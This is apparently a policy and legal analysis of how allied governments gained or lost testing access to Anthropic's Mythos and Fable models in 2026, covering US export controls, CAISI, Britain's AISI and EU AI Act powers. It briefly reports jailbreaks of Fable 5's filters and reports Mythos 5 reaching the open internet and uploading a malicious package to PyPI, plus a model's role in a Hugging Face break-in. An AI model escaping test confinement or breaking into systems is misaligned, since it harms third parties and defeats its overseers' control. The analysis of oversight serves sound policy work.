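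Access for use later depended less on Anthropic's original choice of partners. In October the company moved Glasswing's members into an expanded Cyber Verification Program, where security teams apply for one of three levels of access.

### The NATO summit in Ankara

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, while European governments were still pressing for access. Stanciuc writes that Washington had alternated between restricting exports of these models and expanding allied access through Glasswing. She expected the argument to take place in the corridors, with barely a mention in the official meetings. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, told Politico that NATO had to adapt because AI was changing the threats it faced, and that allies could use the same abilities as their adversaries if they moved first.

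*The Ankara Summit* (Kacprzyk, 2026) says leaders focused mainly on carrying out the previous year's decisions. They reaffirmed their commitment to mutual defence and confirmed pledges to counter Russia, strengthen the defence industry and make European members more responsible for their own security. None of these main decisions settled who could test or use Mythos.

NATO was poorly suited to settling who got access, because Anthropic is not a member and the US government can change an export rule without asking the alliance. Giving a login to one institute in each of NATO's 32 countries would also create a 48 per cent chance of at least one break-in a year, on the illustrative figures used earlier for the network of institutes. A developer would therefore have good reason to prefer separate arrangements with a few countries. A small ally that had hoped to get access through NATO would then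 have to negotiate with Anthropic and the US government by itself.

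## May to July 2026: American first review and the export-control order

While allied governments were asking for Mythos, the American government was arranging to see new models first. On 5 May CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had since renegotiated those earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

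This was a change of course for President Trump, who had cancelled a Biden-era requirement that developers share safety test results with the government. *US to assess new AI models before their release*, an AFP report carried by The Star, named Mythos as the immediate cause.

According to NIST, evaluators from across the American government may join CAISI's tests, and specialists from several agencies give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The announcement doesn't mention a foreign partner, whereas the one in August 2024 included a promise to work closely with the British institute, AISI. The omission doesn't show that CAISI had stopped cooperating with AISI.

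### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies until 1 August to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

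By the same date, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. They are a maximum, so a developer and the government could agree on a week. But if a developer finishes a model five weeks before its planned launch and gives the government the full 30 days, a foreign institute that gets access only when the other partners do would have five days left, too few for full expert attacks on the safeguards.

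The order never mentions allied governments. It calls for officials to help American agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure get access to covered models where appropriate, and its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A foreign institute could perhaps qualify as a trusted partner, since the order doesn't limit that term to American organisations. The order also doesn't forbid a developer from letting AISI test a model during the American preview. But an ally that wanted either of these things would have to negotiate for it, with no provision in the order to cite in support.

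Allies may not learn that a model has crossed the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that developers themselves may not know in advance whether their models qualify, because the criteria are classified. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers, but here too it does not mention foreign governments. British officials might find out through the intelligence partnership between the NSA and GCHQ, but a country without such a partnership would have to ask the developer. The government must also accept nondisclosure terms when it receives a model, and depending on how the agencies write them, these terms could stop American testers from sharing results with an ally.

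The order includes a disclaimer that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves departments' existing legal powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, its authority to control exports.

### Eighteen days of export controls

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, three days after it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Department. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required Anthropic to get an individual licence before sharing either model with any foreign national anywhere in the world. A breach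 could bring criminal penalties. The requirement would last until the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, changed or withdrew it.

The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also cut off cyber defenders from international partners.

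Britain lobbied for an exemption over the following weekend. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. An American official told the New York Post that exempting even a G7 country would be "completely illogical" (reposted by Awesome Capital as *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models*, 2026).

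The official had a point about the request as the Post described it, which covered British nationals and companies. Anthropic would have had to identify its British users when it couldn't even separate Americans from foreigners, and anyone who obtained a British account could have used the same jailbreak. An exemption for a few dozen named testers at AISI would have avoided both problems. The published accounts don't indicate whether Britain asked for one.

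On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that partly lifted the ban on Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter at length. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained under export control. Anthropic said the approved organisations were American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A British government tester in London therefore apparently still could not use Mythos 5, although a British engineer at a listed American company could.

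On the same day, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did so at the government's request, without an export-control letter. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and Axios reports that the company had described such reviews as unsustainable.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to a set of security commitments, and that access began to return on 1 July. Britain therefore regained access at the same time as everyone else. Two weeks earlier, American officials had indicated that any rollback would probably be global, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

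### What happened to AISI's access

AISI had tested both models before their launch, so the order came too late to stop its main evaluations. A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access before launch. She said that both models were by then unavailable worldwide and that Britain was in touch with the American government, according to Parallel Parliament.

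AISI probably lost access to both models from 12 June until the controls ended. It is a foreign organisation, the published accounts of the first letter mention no exception for governments, and Anthropic described the organisations exempted on 26 June as American. The minister's answer also suggests that AISI lost access, but it isn't conclusive because testers sometimes use separate versions of a model that aren't available to customers. There appears to be no public record of AISI receiving a licence, or of it keeping or losing a login.

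If AISI did lose access, the timing was bad for its safeguards work. Xander Davies of AISI's red team had written that his team developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 "within a few hours of access". It worked on single questions, and after two more days it sometimes also got the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Davies called this substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. His team already knew how to break the filters and could have helped to test a repair from outside the company, but during the ban it would have needed an American licence to do so.

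### When sending a prompt counts as an export

American export rules cover goods, software and technology. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, such as the design of a missile part. Sending any of these out of the country is an export. Revealing technology to someone is a release. When the recipient is a foreigner on American soil, the law counts the release as an export to their home country, known as a deemed export.

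Model weights fit these definitions fairly well. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) calls them the cleanest fit for export control. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers but not customers in London or Tokyo.

The letter went further and treated access to the running model as needing a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is a considerable stretch. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees the answer but not the weights or source code.

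The Commerce Department could reply that answers do reveal the model through distillation, which Anthropic has often accused Chinese companies of doing. The Harvard essay counters with the rule for object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. If this laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chat a controlled release. The comparison is persuasive for foreigners inside the United States but less helpful for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export.

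Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead treat individual answers as technology. If a model writes instructions for using a controlled hacking tool, those instructions might be information "necessary" for the tool's use, and they do cross the border. This argument is more plausible for Mythos 5 than for most software. But it would justify controls only on particular dangerous answers, and the letter covered the whole model, including harmless uses such as help with spreadsheets. The government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, a claim Anthropic disputed.

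### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's letter cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. The act also provides for public notice and consultation between agencies. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had followed that process before it identified the models as such a technology. Their letter, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and whether other companies' models could do the same things.

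Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, discussed the order at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that the order had not gone through an interagency review, and that Kessler thought none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter.

The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. It lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Britain, Japan and Canada aren't on that list, but the letter applied to their citizens too. The law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to impose a worldwide requirement on every foreign person (*Commerce Department Extends Export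 Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

The department would probably cite diversion, and the letter of 26 June refers to "diversion risks". A Chinese agency could steal a British tester's login or pay someone in Canada to ask its questions. That risk is real, but it exists for almost anything an American company sells abroad. It is also much lower for a vetted government institute with a few named users than for an anonymous subscriber, and the first letter treated them alike.

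### Older opinions on remote use

For years American companies had assumed that foreign customers could use software on American servers without an export licence. They relied on three advisory opinions from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which were still on its website in June 2026. Only two of the three, from 2009 and 2014, deal directly with remote users.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that renting out computing power over the internet is outside the export rules, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. The provider also doesn't have to ask about the user's nationality. But the rules do cover non-public manuals or technical help that explain how to use the service. Other restrictions apply if the provider knows it is helping with certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

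Under the 2011 opinion, a cloud provider did not need deemed-export licences for its own foreign computer administrators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2013). The opinion only weakly supports the same conclusion for Anthropic's foreign engineers, because the administrators maintained systems that held customers' data, while Anthropic's staff may work directly with the company's own weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) comes closest to an allied institute's situation. A company had asked about foreign government users of encryption software that stayed on an American server. The bureau answered that a user who sends data to the server and gets processed data back has not received an export of software, so the bureau had no basis for requiring a licence. The company's question concerned governments outside a list of favoured countries.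 Britain is on that list, so its case is easier still.

However, the bureau wrote that there "may be export of technology in this context", and Rozenshtein's theory about answers would rely on that wording. The opinions were also based on the facts each company described, and none of those companies had software that could find an unknown flaw and write an attack for it. The bureau could reasonably have revised its view for such a model, but it would have been fairer to publish the new view before enforcing it.

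Two attempts to write new law also bear on the question. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put some model weights on the control list but did not mention remote use of a model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and did not enforce it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill was still pending at the end of June.

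Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks the bureau lacks this power today. That inference is fair but limited, because one chamber's vote in 2026 can't determine what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency might already have.

### One British official's question

If an AISI official in London sends a question to Mythos 5, a server in the United States that holds the weights computes an answer and sends the text back to London.

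Under the older opinions, the official has not received any software, and it makes no difference that he works for a government. Anthropic doesn't have to ask about his nationality. Only the answer has crossed the border. A summary of a public report seems unlikely to contain controlled technology, but a working attack on a power station's control software might count as technology, and whether it needed a licence would depend on what it contained and where it went.

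Under the letter of 12 June, Anthropic needs a licence before the official can ask any question, whatever its content, because he is a foreign person. Having an American employee of AISI ask instead would not obviously help, since the rules also count organisations incorporated abroad as foreign persons.

| What the official does | Older opinions and ordinary rules | Letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
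| Asks a question from London | No export of software; a dangerous answer might be an export of technology | Licence needed |
| Asks the same question on a visit to San Francisco | Probably no deemed export, unless the answer reveals controlled technology | Licence needed |
| Gets a confidential briefing on how to use the system | Export rules apply; a licence may or may not be necessary | Not clearly covered |
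| Receives a copy of the weights | Probably an export of technology, but the 2025 control on weights is not in force | Licence needed |

The briefing matters because testers need information from developers as well as access to the model. Some of what OpenAI and Anthropic have told AISI about their safeguards could count as technical help under the 2009 opinion, so the rules may have applied to parts of British testing long before June 2026. That doesn't mean anyone broke the rules, since much technology can go to Britain without a licence.

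The older opinions also give less protection to deeper access. White-box access reveals part of how the model works, so it looks much more like a release of technology than a chat does, even if the weights never leave the server. An institute that wants such access would be wise to get written American permission first.

The regulations already contain an exception, in section 740.11, for some exports to the agencies of cooperating governments, and it appears to fit AISI. Under the older opinions, the London official would not need it for ordinary questions. It would probably not have helped him under the letter, because the bureau had told Anthropic to get an individual licence for every foreign person. A company that relied on a general exception instead would have risked prosecution. American officials also refused Britain's request for an exemption, apparently without suggesting that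 one already existed for its government. The bureau has not published a ruling on this, so a lawyer could argue that the exception applies if another letter came. The exception would not cover a British bank, which is not a government agency.

### The dispute over the reasons

The government's case rested on a jailbreak of Fable 5. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated it. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly used export control as a last resort. He claimed the jailbreak gave users the equivalent of a working cyber weapon.

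Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem. The company wrote that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that this had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic said the government had given only verbal evidence. It added that if regulators recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers would have to stop releasing frontier models, because nobody knows how to prevent all such jailbreaks.

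Neither side has published enough to settle this. The result of a jailbreak depends heavily on the code the model is given, and a method that finds old bugs in one program might find new ones in another. AISI's progress against the same filters makes it harder to believe they were as strong as Anthropic implied. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed Anthropic in an open letter, and the government restored Fable 5 within three weeks. Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

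The order was also a poor fit for the problem, though export control was the quickest tool available. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, whom export law doesn't cover. Mythos 5 had no hacking filters and went only to vetted partners, so a fault in Fable's filters was a weak reason to withdraw Mythos 5 from those partners.

CEPA, a Washington think tank, objected that both governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its launch and that officials then disabled it with a mechanism meant for foreign adversaries. Careful testing before release therefore doesn't protect an ally's access afterwards. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, warned against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe or any other ally, and thought it might reflect a genuine security concern. Americans lost the models too, which supports his view of the motive. But a British hospital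 that depended on Fable 5 would have lost it whatever the motive. The European Commission warned only that the controls should not be discriminatory.

In July, Kessler told the House committee that the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risks, and that CAISI was the unit responsible for such assessments. He did not say exactly what CAISI had found about Fable 5. His evidence raised a different difficulty for testers. Developers give CAISI models with their safeguards removed on the understanding that it wants to help them, but its parent department had now pulled two models from the market. If AISI reports a serious jailbreak to Washington, it could help trigger an order that cuts off its own access.

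### The lawsuit by Legion LegalTech

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington and asked the judge to cancel the order. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers are informational materials, which a separate economic sanctions law protects from certain controls.

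The court never ruled on these legal questions because Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, reported on 31 July in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). That was sensible for Legion, which had its product back. The department has withdrawn the licence requirement but has not given up its theory that remote use can be an export.

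An allied government would find it awkward to bring the next case itself, because it needs the goodwill of the partner it would be suing. It may have to wait for another company to sue, and a company will usually settle or withdraw once it can work again. Courts might therefore never review a short ban.

### Approval of partners in July and August

In July the government set up Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had called for. Its official purpose is to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes. CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would also let the White House decide which organisations receive new models. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that Anthropic's list of Glasswing partners and OpenAI's list for a similar programme, Daybreak, would now need explicit government approval. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access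 to frontier AI* summarises the report.

A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary. Both accounts could be accurate if no rule requires a company to submit its list but no company is willing to risk the consequences of withholding it. At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

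For an ally, approval by list is in some ways better than an export ban. Washington could add AISI or a Japanese bank by name without opening the model to a whole country, which would have answered its main objection to the British request in June. But the ally then needs approval from both the developer and the White House, and the White House has published no criteria for its decision.

The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August, but only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, know its details. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that outsiders can't judge the quality of the tests or see who helped shape the framework.

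There is a good case for keeping the hacking tests secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn which skills the government fears. It is much harder to justify secrecy about the rule on whether foreign institutes may test at the same time as American ones. An attacker would learn nothing useful from that rule, and AISI would need to know it to plan its work. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models.

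## The European Union's requests for access and its legal powers

Britain tested American models with their developers' consent. European Union law lets the European Commission demand access, but the Commission could not enforce that law against model developers until 2 August 2026. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the Commission could only request access.

### Weeks of asking in the spring

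By 11 May, the Commission had spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to the model and had met the company four or five times, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, but the company declined, citing short notice. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, told the committee that her staff had also talked to Anthropic but had not got access, according to *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* (LaCasse). That month, 30 members of the Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, calling for ENISA to get access to the model.

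Anthropic may not have been free to grant the EU access. Schaefer writes that Washington opposed wider access on security grounds. That doesn't explain why Britain had access and the EU didn't, unless American officials treated the two differently. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested to Schaefer that the reason might be that AISI had a proven record while the AI Office was "an unknown quantity".

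OpenAI took advantage of the gap by offering the Commission its newest hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who runs the company's dealings with governments, made the offer in a letter in May. He extended it to European businesses and national governments, and included security briefings from OpenAI's engineers. The offer was good publicity at a rival's expense, but it also gave European defenders something they could use. At the hearing, Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, played down the lack of access to Mythos, saying that companies were already fixing their software with less sophisticated models.

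### From Anthropic's offer to ENISA's first tests

Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco at the end of May. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing. Anthropic thus chose ENISA over the AI Office, which regulates the company.

Anthropic and the EU still had to agree on terms. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains that the EU needed a secure way to use the model. They were also negotiating how far Anthropic's access to EU systems would extend when European bodies used Mythos, according to a Financial Times report cited in heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. A defender who uses a model to check its network has to expose that network to the model, so ENISA also had secrets to protect.

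The American export order of 12 June then cut off access for foreigners. On 1 July, the day after the controls ended, the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as quoted in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

Another ten weeks passed before the Commission announced, on 10 September, that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts this with OpenAI, which gave ENISA access to Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI had already released Astra, whereas Mythos 5 was still restricted. But the delay mattered because, by AISI's estimate of how quickly open-weight models catch up, criminals might have been able to download a model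 like Mythos Preview as early as August.

ENISA also did not get access to Mythos 5.1, the newer version, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission said which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency was testing, so outsiders can't tell how closely its results would apply to the version Glasswing partners were using. The EU had gained a further reason to want its own tests one day before the announcement, when Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software.

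The Commission has not said whether its coming powers helped it get access. Anthropic made its offer two months before those powers took effect, so nobody had compelled it, but it knew when they would start. In May, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had said that the EU would make sure it got access, if needed, once enforcement began. As of early December, there appears to be no public record of ENISA publishing its findings, receiving Mythos 5.1 or using Mythos to repair European systems.

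### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act gives the European Commission two ways to investigate a model, and the less intrusive is a request for information. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can ask a developer for the documentation that the Act requires it to keep, and for anything else needed to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must state its purpose, its legal basis, a deadline and the fines for misleading answers.

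The heavier one is an evaluation of the model itself. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* allows this on two grounds, after the AI Office has consulted a board of member states' representatives:

- to check whether the developer is complying, if the information from an Article 91 request is insufficient
- to investigate systemic risks across the Union, meaning large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel

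The AI Office can use the second ground without first asking for documents, so this is probably the faster way to get access to a model that is good at hacking. On either ground, the Commission can request access to the model and appoint independent experts to test it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how much access to a model the Commission can request. The Commission can ask for an ordinary interface, source code, weights, or the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can ask to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it. It can also ask for every level of access the developer's own employees have. Its decision must specify which of these it wants and by when.

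On paper, the Commission's powers go further than any access Britain's AISI is publicly known to have had. The Commission can order a developer to switch off logging of the Commission's testers if the evaluation needs that secrecy. Britain obtained this in 2023 only as an informal compromise.

The regulation lets each decision specify whether testers examine the weights on the developer's servers or receive a copy. It requires outside experts to maintain appropriate security protocols but does not set a security level that they or the Commission must meet.

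Finding experts may also be difficult. The Commission must consider their ties to the developer, including any contracts from at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to an appointment. People with recent experience of testing unreleased models often got it by working with the companies that made them.

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer that fails to give access up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before formal proceedings begin, it can order a developer to keep a model off the market if the case is urgent and there appears to be an infringement.

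So far, the Commission has mostly used its lighter tools. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it says that it prefers technical dialogue with developers and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Regnier reminded developers that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December the Commission had not publicly announced an Article 92 decision requiring access to a model.

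A shortage of testers may limit the EU more than the law does, since using a legal right to examine a model's internals requires people who know what to look for. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), while AISI has more than 100 technical staff.

### Models that are not on the EU market

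The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that places a model on the Union market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company does this when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The law firm Freshfields notes in its summary of the Commission's examples that offering a model through an interface or a cloud service can count as placing it on the market.

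That left the Commission in a weak position in April. Anthropic's launch partners were all American, and there was no public evidence that anyone was using Mythos Preview in the EU. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a law firm's analysis, questions whether the EU had any authority over the model at that stage. It suggests Anthropic could also rely on an exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS thinks Glasswing probably didn't count as that. This is debatable, since the partners were looking for flaws in software that people use.

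The Commission had a better case for Mythos 5, which has the same weights as the generally released Fable 5. If Fable 5 is on sale in the EU, the Commission could argue that Mythos 5 is already on the market because it is the same model with fewer filters. Anthropic could answer that it supplies the two as separate products to different customers. Cornelißen reports that the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU.

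Some legal advice may discourage sharing. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* recommends that American developers exclude EU use in their contracts if they want to stay outside the Act. A developer that followed this advice would have a reason to turn away European partners, and perhaps to hesitate before giving ENISA access.

It is harder to decide whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company. The Commission's guidance exempts a model used only for internal processes if it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. Weil concludes on that basis that internal use is generally exempt. But Recital 97 of the Act says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, and a withheld frontier model would normally be one of these. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties by itself,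 so a developer could still argue that it had never placed the model on the market.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) finds four ways to read the Act as covering internal models and examines the objections, particularly the Act's exemption for scientific research and development. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points to the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI found that a model used only for internal research had the broadest confirmed role in it. Once a model has broken into another company's systems, it is hard to call its use purely internal. However, an argument that depends on such an incident would give the Commission access only after the harm had occurred.

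| Where the model is | Commission's case for access |
|---|---|
| On sale in the EU | Strong |
| Supplied free to selected companies in the EU | Fairly strong if the supply is part of a commercial activity |
| Restricted, but with the same weights as a model on sale in the EU | Reasonable but untested |
| Used only inside the developer | Disputed |
| Supplied only outside the EU | Weak |

A developer that knows it is building one of the most advanced models has to tell the Commission, so the Commission could still learn that a model exists before the UK has tested it. This notice is much less useful than access to the model.

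### What the Code of Practice promises outside evaluators

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Most relevant developers, including Anthropic, have signed it. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk before it goes on the market. Exceptions include when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when the developer has searched properly but can't find a qualified evaluator.

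The Code also commits developers to giving some outside evaluators free access after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. An allied government's institute might qualify, but the Code doesn't entitle any particular institute to an invitation, so a developer could choose a private firm instead of AISI.

Developers and evaluators can dispute what counts as "appropriate" access because each can read the word in their own favour. A developer worried about theft may think queries to a filtered model are appropriate. An evaluator looking for hidden abilities may want AL2 access, but the Code doesn't oblige the developer to accept that reading.

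Under the Commission's own regulation, the access it requests must also be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The Commission decides what is appropriate and writes it into a binding decision, whereas an outside evaluator under the Code has to negotiate access. Signatories have some incentive to be generous, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

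### A legal power compared with an invitation

A power set out in published law benefits developers as well as governments. The Commission must give reasons for a request, specify the access it wants and set a deadline. Before it imposes a fine, it must tell the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. By contrast, the American letter of June took effect within hours, and Anthropic said the government had given only verbal evidence for it. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* welcomed the legal certainty of the EU's procedure.

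The Commission can also fine Anthropic if it refuses an Article 92 request for access to a model on sale in Europe, a power AISI lacks.

It is still reasonable for developers to be reluctant to show a regulator their weaknesses, and that reluctance affects what they share as well as whether they grant access. Staff who expect lawyers to read their answers will probably volunteer less. Even a regulator that can compel a developer to hand over documents can't easily make an engineer mention a problem nobody has asked about.

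Sending Mythos 5 to ENISA only partly avoided this difficulty. ENISA can't fine Anthropic, but it is still an EU body, and the Commission took part in the negotiations. Anthropic and ENISA have not published terms on whether the AI Office may see the results. If it may, developers will have reason to treat ENISA as they treat the regulator. Otherwise, ENISA could know about a danger without the AI Office, which has the power to act, knowing about it.

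### If Brussels requires access and Washington refuses

No developer has yet faced conflicting orders from the Commission and the Commerce Department, because the American controls ended about a month before the Commission's powers began. But the Commission could give an American developer 30 days to let the Commission's testers examine the internals of a model on sale in Europe, while the Commerce Department requires a licence to share those internals with any foreign national and refuses to grant one.

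The developer would risk criminal penalties in the United States if it gave access, and a fine in Europe if it didn't. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation excuses a company because another government has forbidden it to comply. The developer still has several lawful options:

1. **Ask for time.** It can apply for the licence at once and send the Commission a reasoned request for an extension before the deadline. The Commission can refuse if the delay would harm its investigation.
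2. **Give what American law allows.** It can supply documents and test results that contain no controlled technology. They would have to be accurate, since misleading the Commission is a separate ground for a fine.
3. **Propose another tester.** CAISI could run the Commission's tests and send back the scores, if both governments agreed. Appointing an American expert wouldn't be enough by itself, because the expert would be working for a foreign body and the findings might still need a licence to leave the country.
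4. **Go to court.** It can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts and ask them to suspend it in the meantime. It can also contest the American refusal, though a ruling might come too late to matter.
5. **Leave the market.** It can stop supplying the model in the EU. That would limit the Commission's interest in the model, but would not erase an earlier failure to give access, which the Commission can punish for five years.

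It could not lawfully give the testers a login without a licence, or tell the Commission that access was technically impossible when the obstacle was American law.

If the case led to a fine, the developer would struggle to argue that its refusal was unintentional, because it would have known what it was refusing. It would do better to argue about the amount, since the Commission has to act proportionately and consider the gravity and duration of the infringement. A company that had applied for a licence and offered alternatives would have a good case for a small fine or none. No court has decided such a case under the Act, so this is a forecast.

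Most American companies facing possible prosecution at home and a fine abroad would obey Washington. The Commission could then threaten to restrict the model in Europe. If Washington let the company sell to Europeans but barred European regulators from inspecting the model's internals, the developer would risk losing its European customers and would have a strong reason to press Washington for the licence. The threat would have no effect if the American order had already cut off every foreign user, as the June order did.

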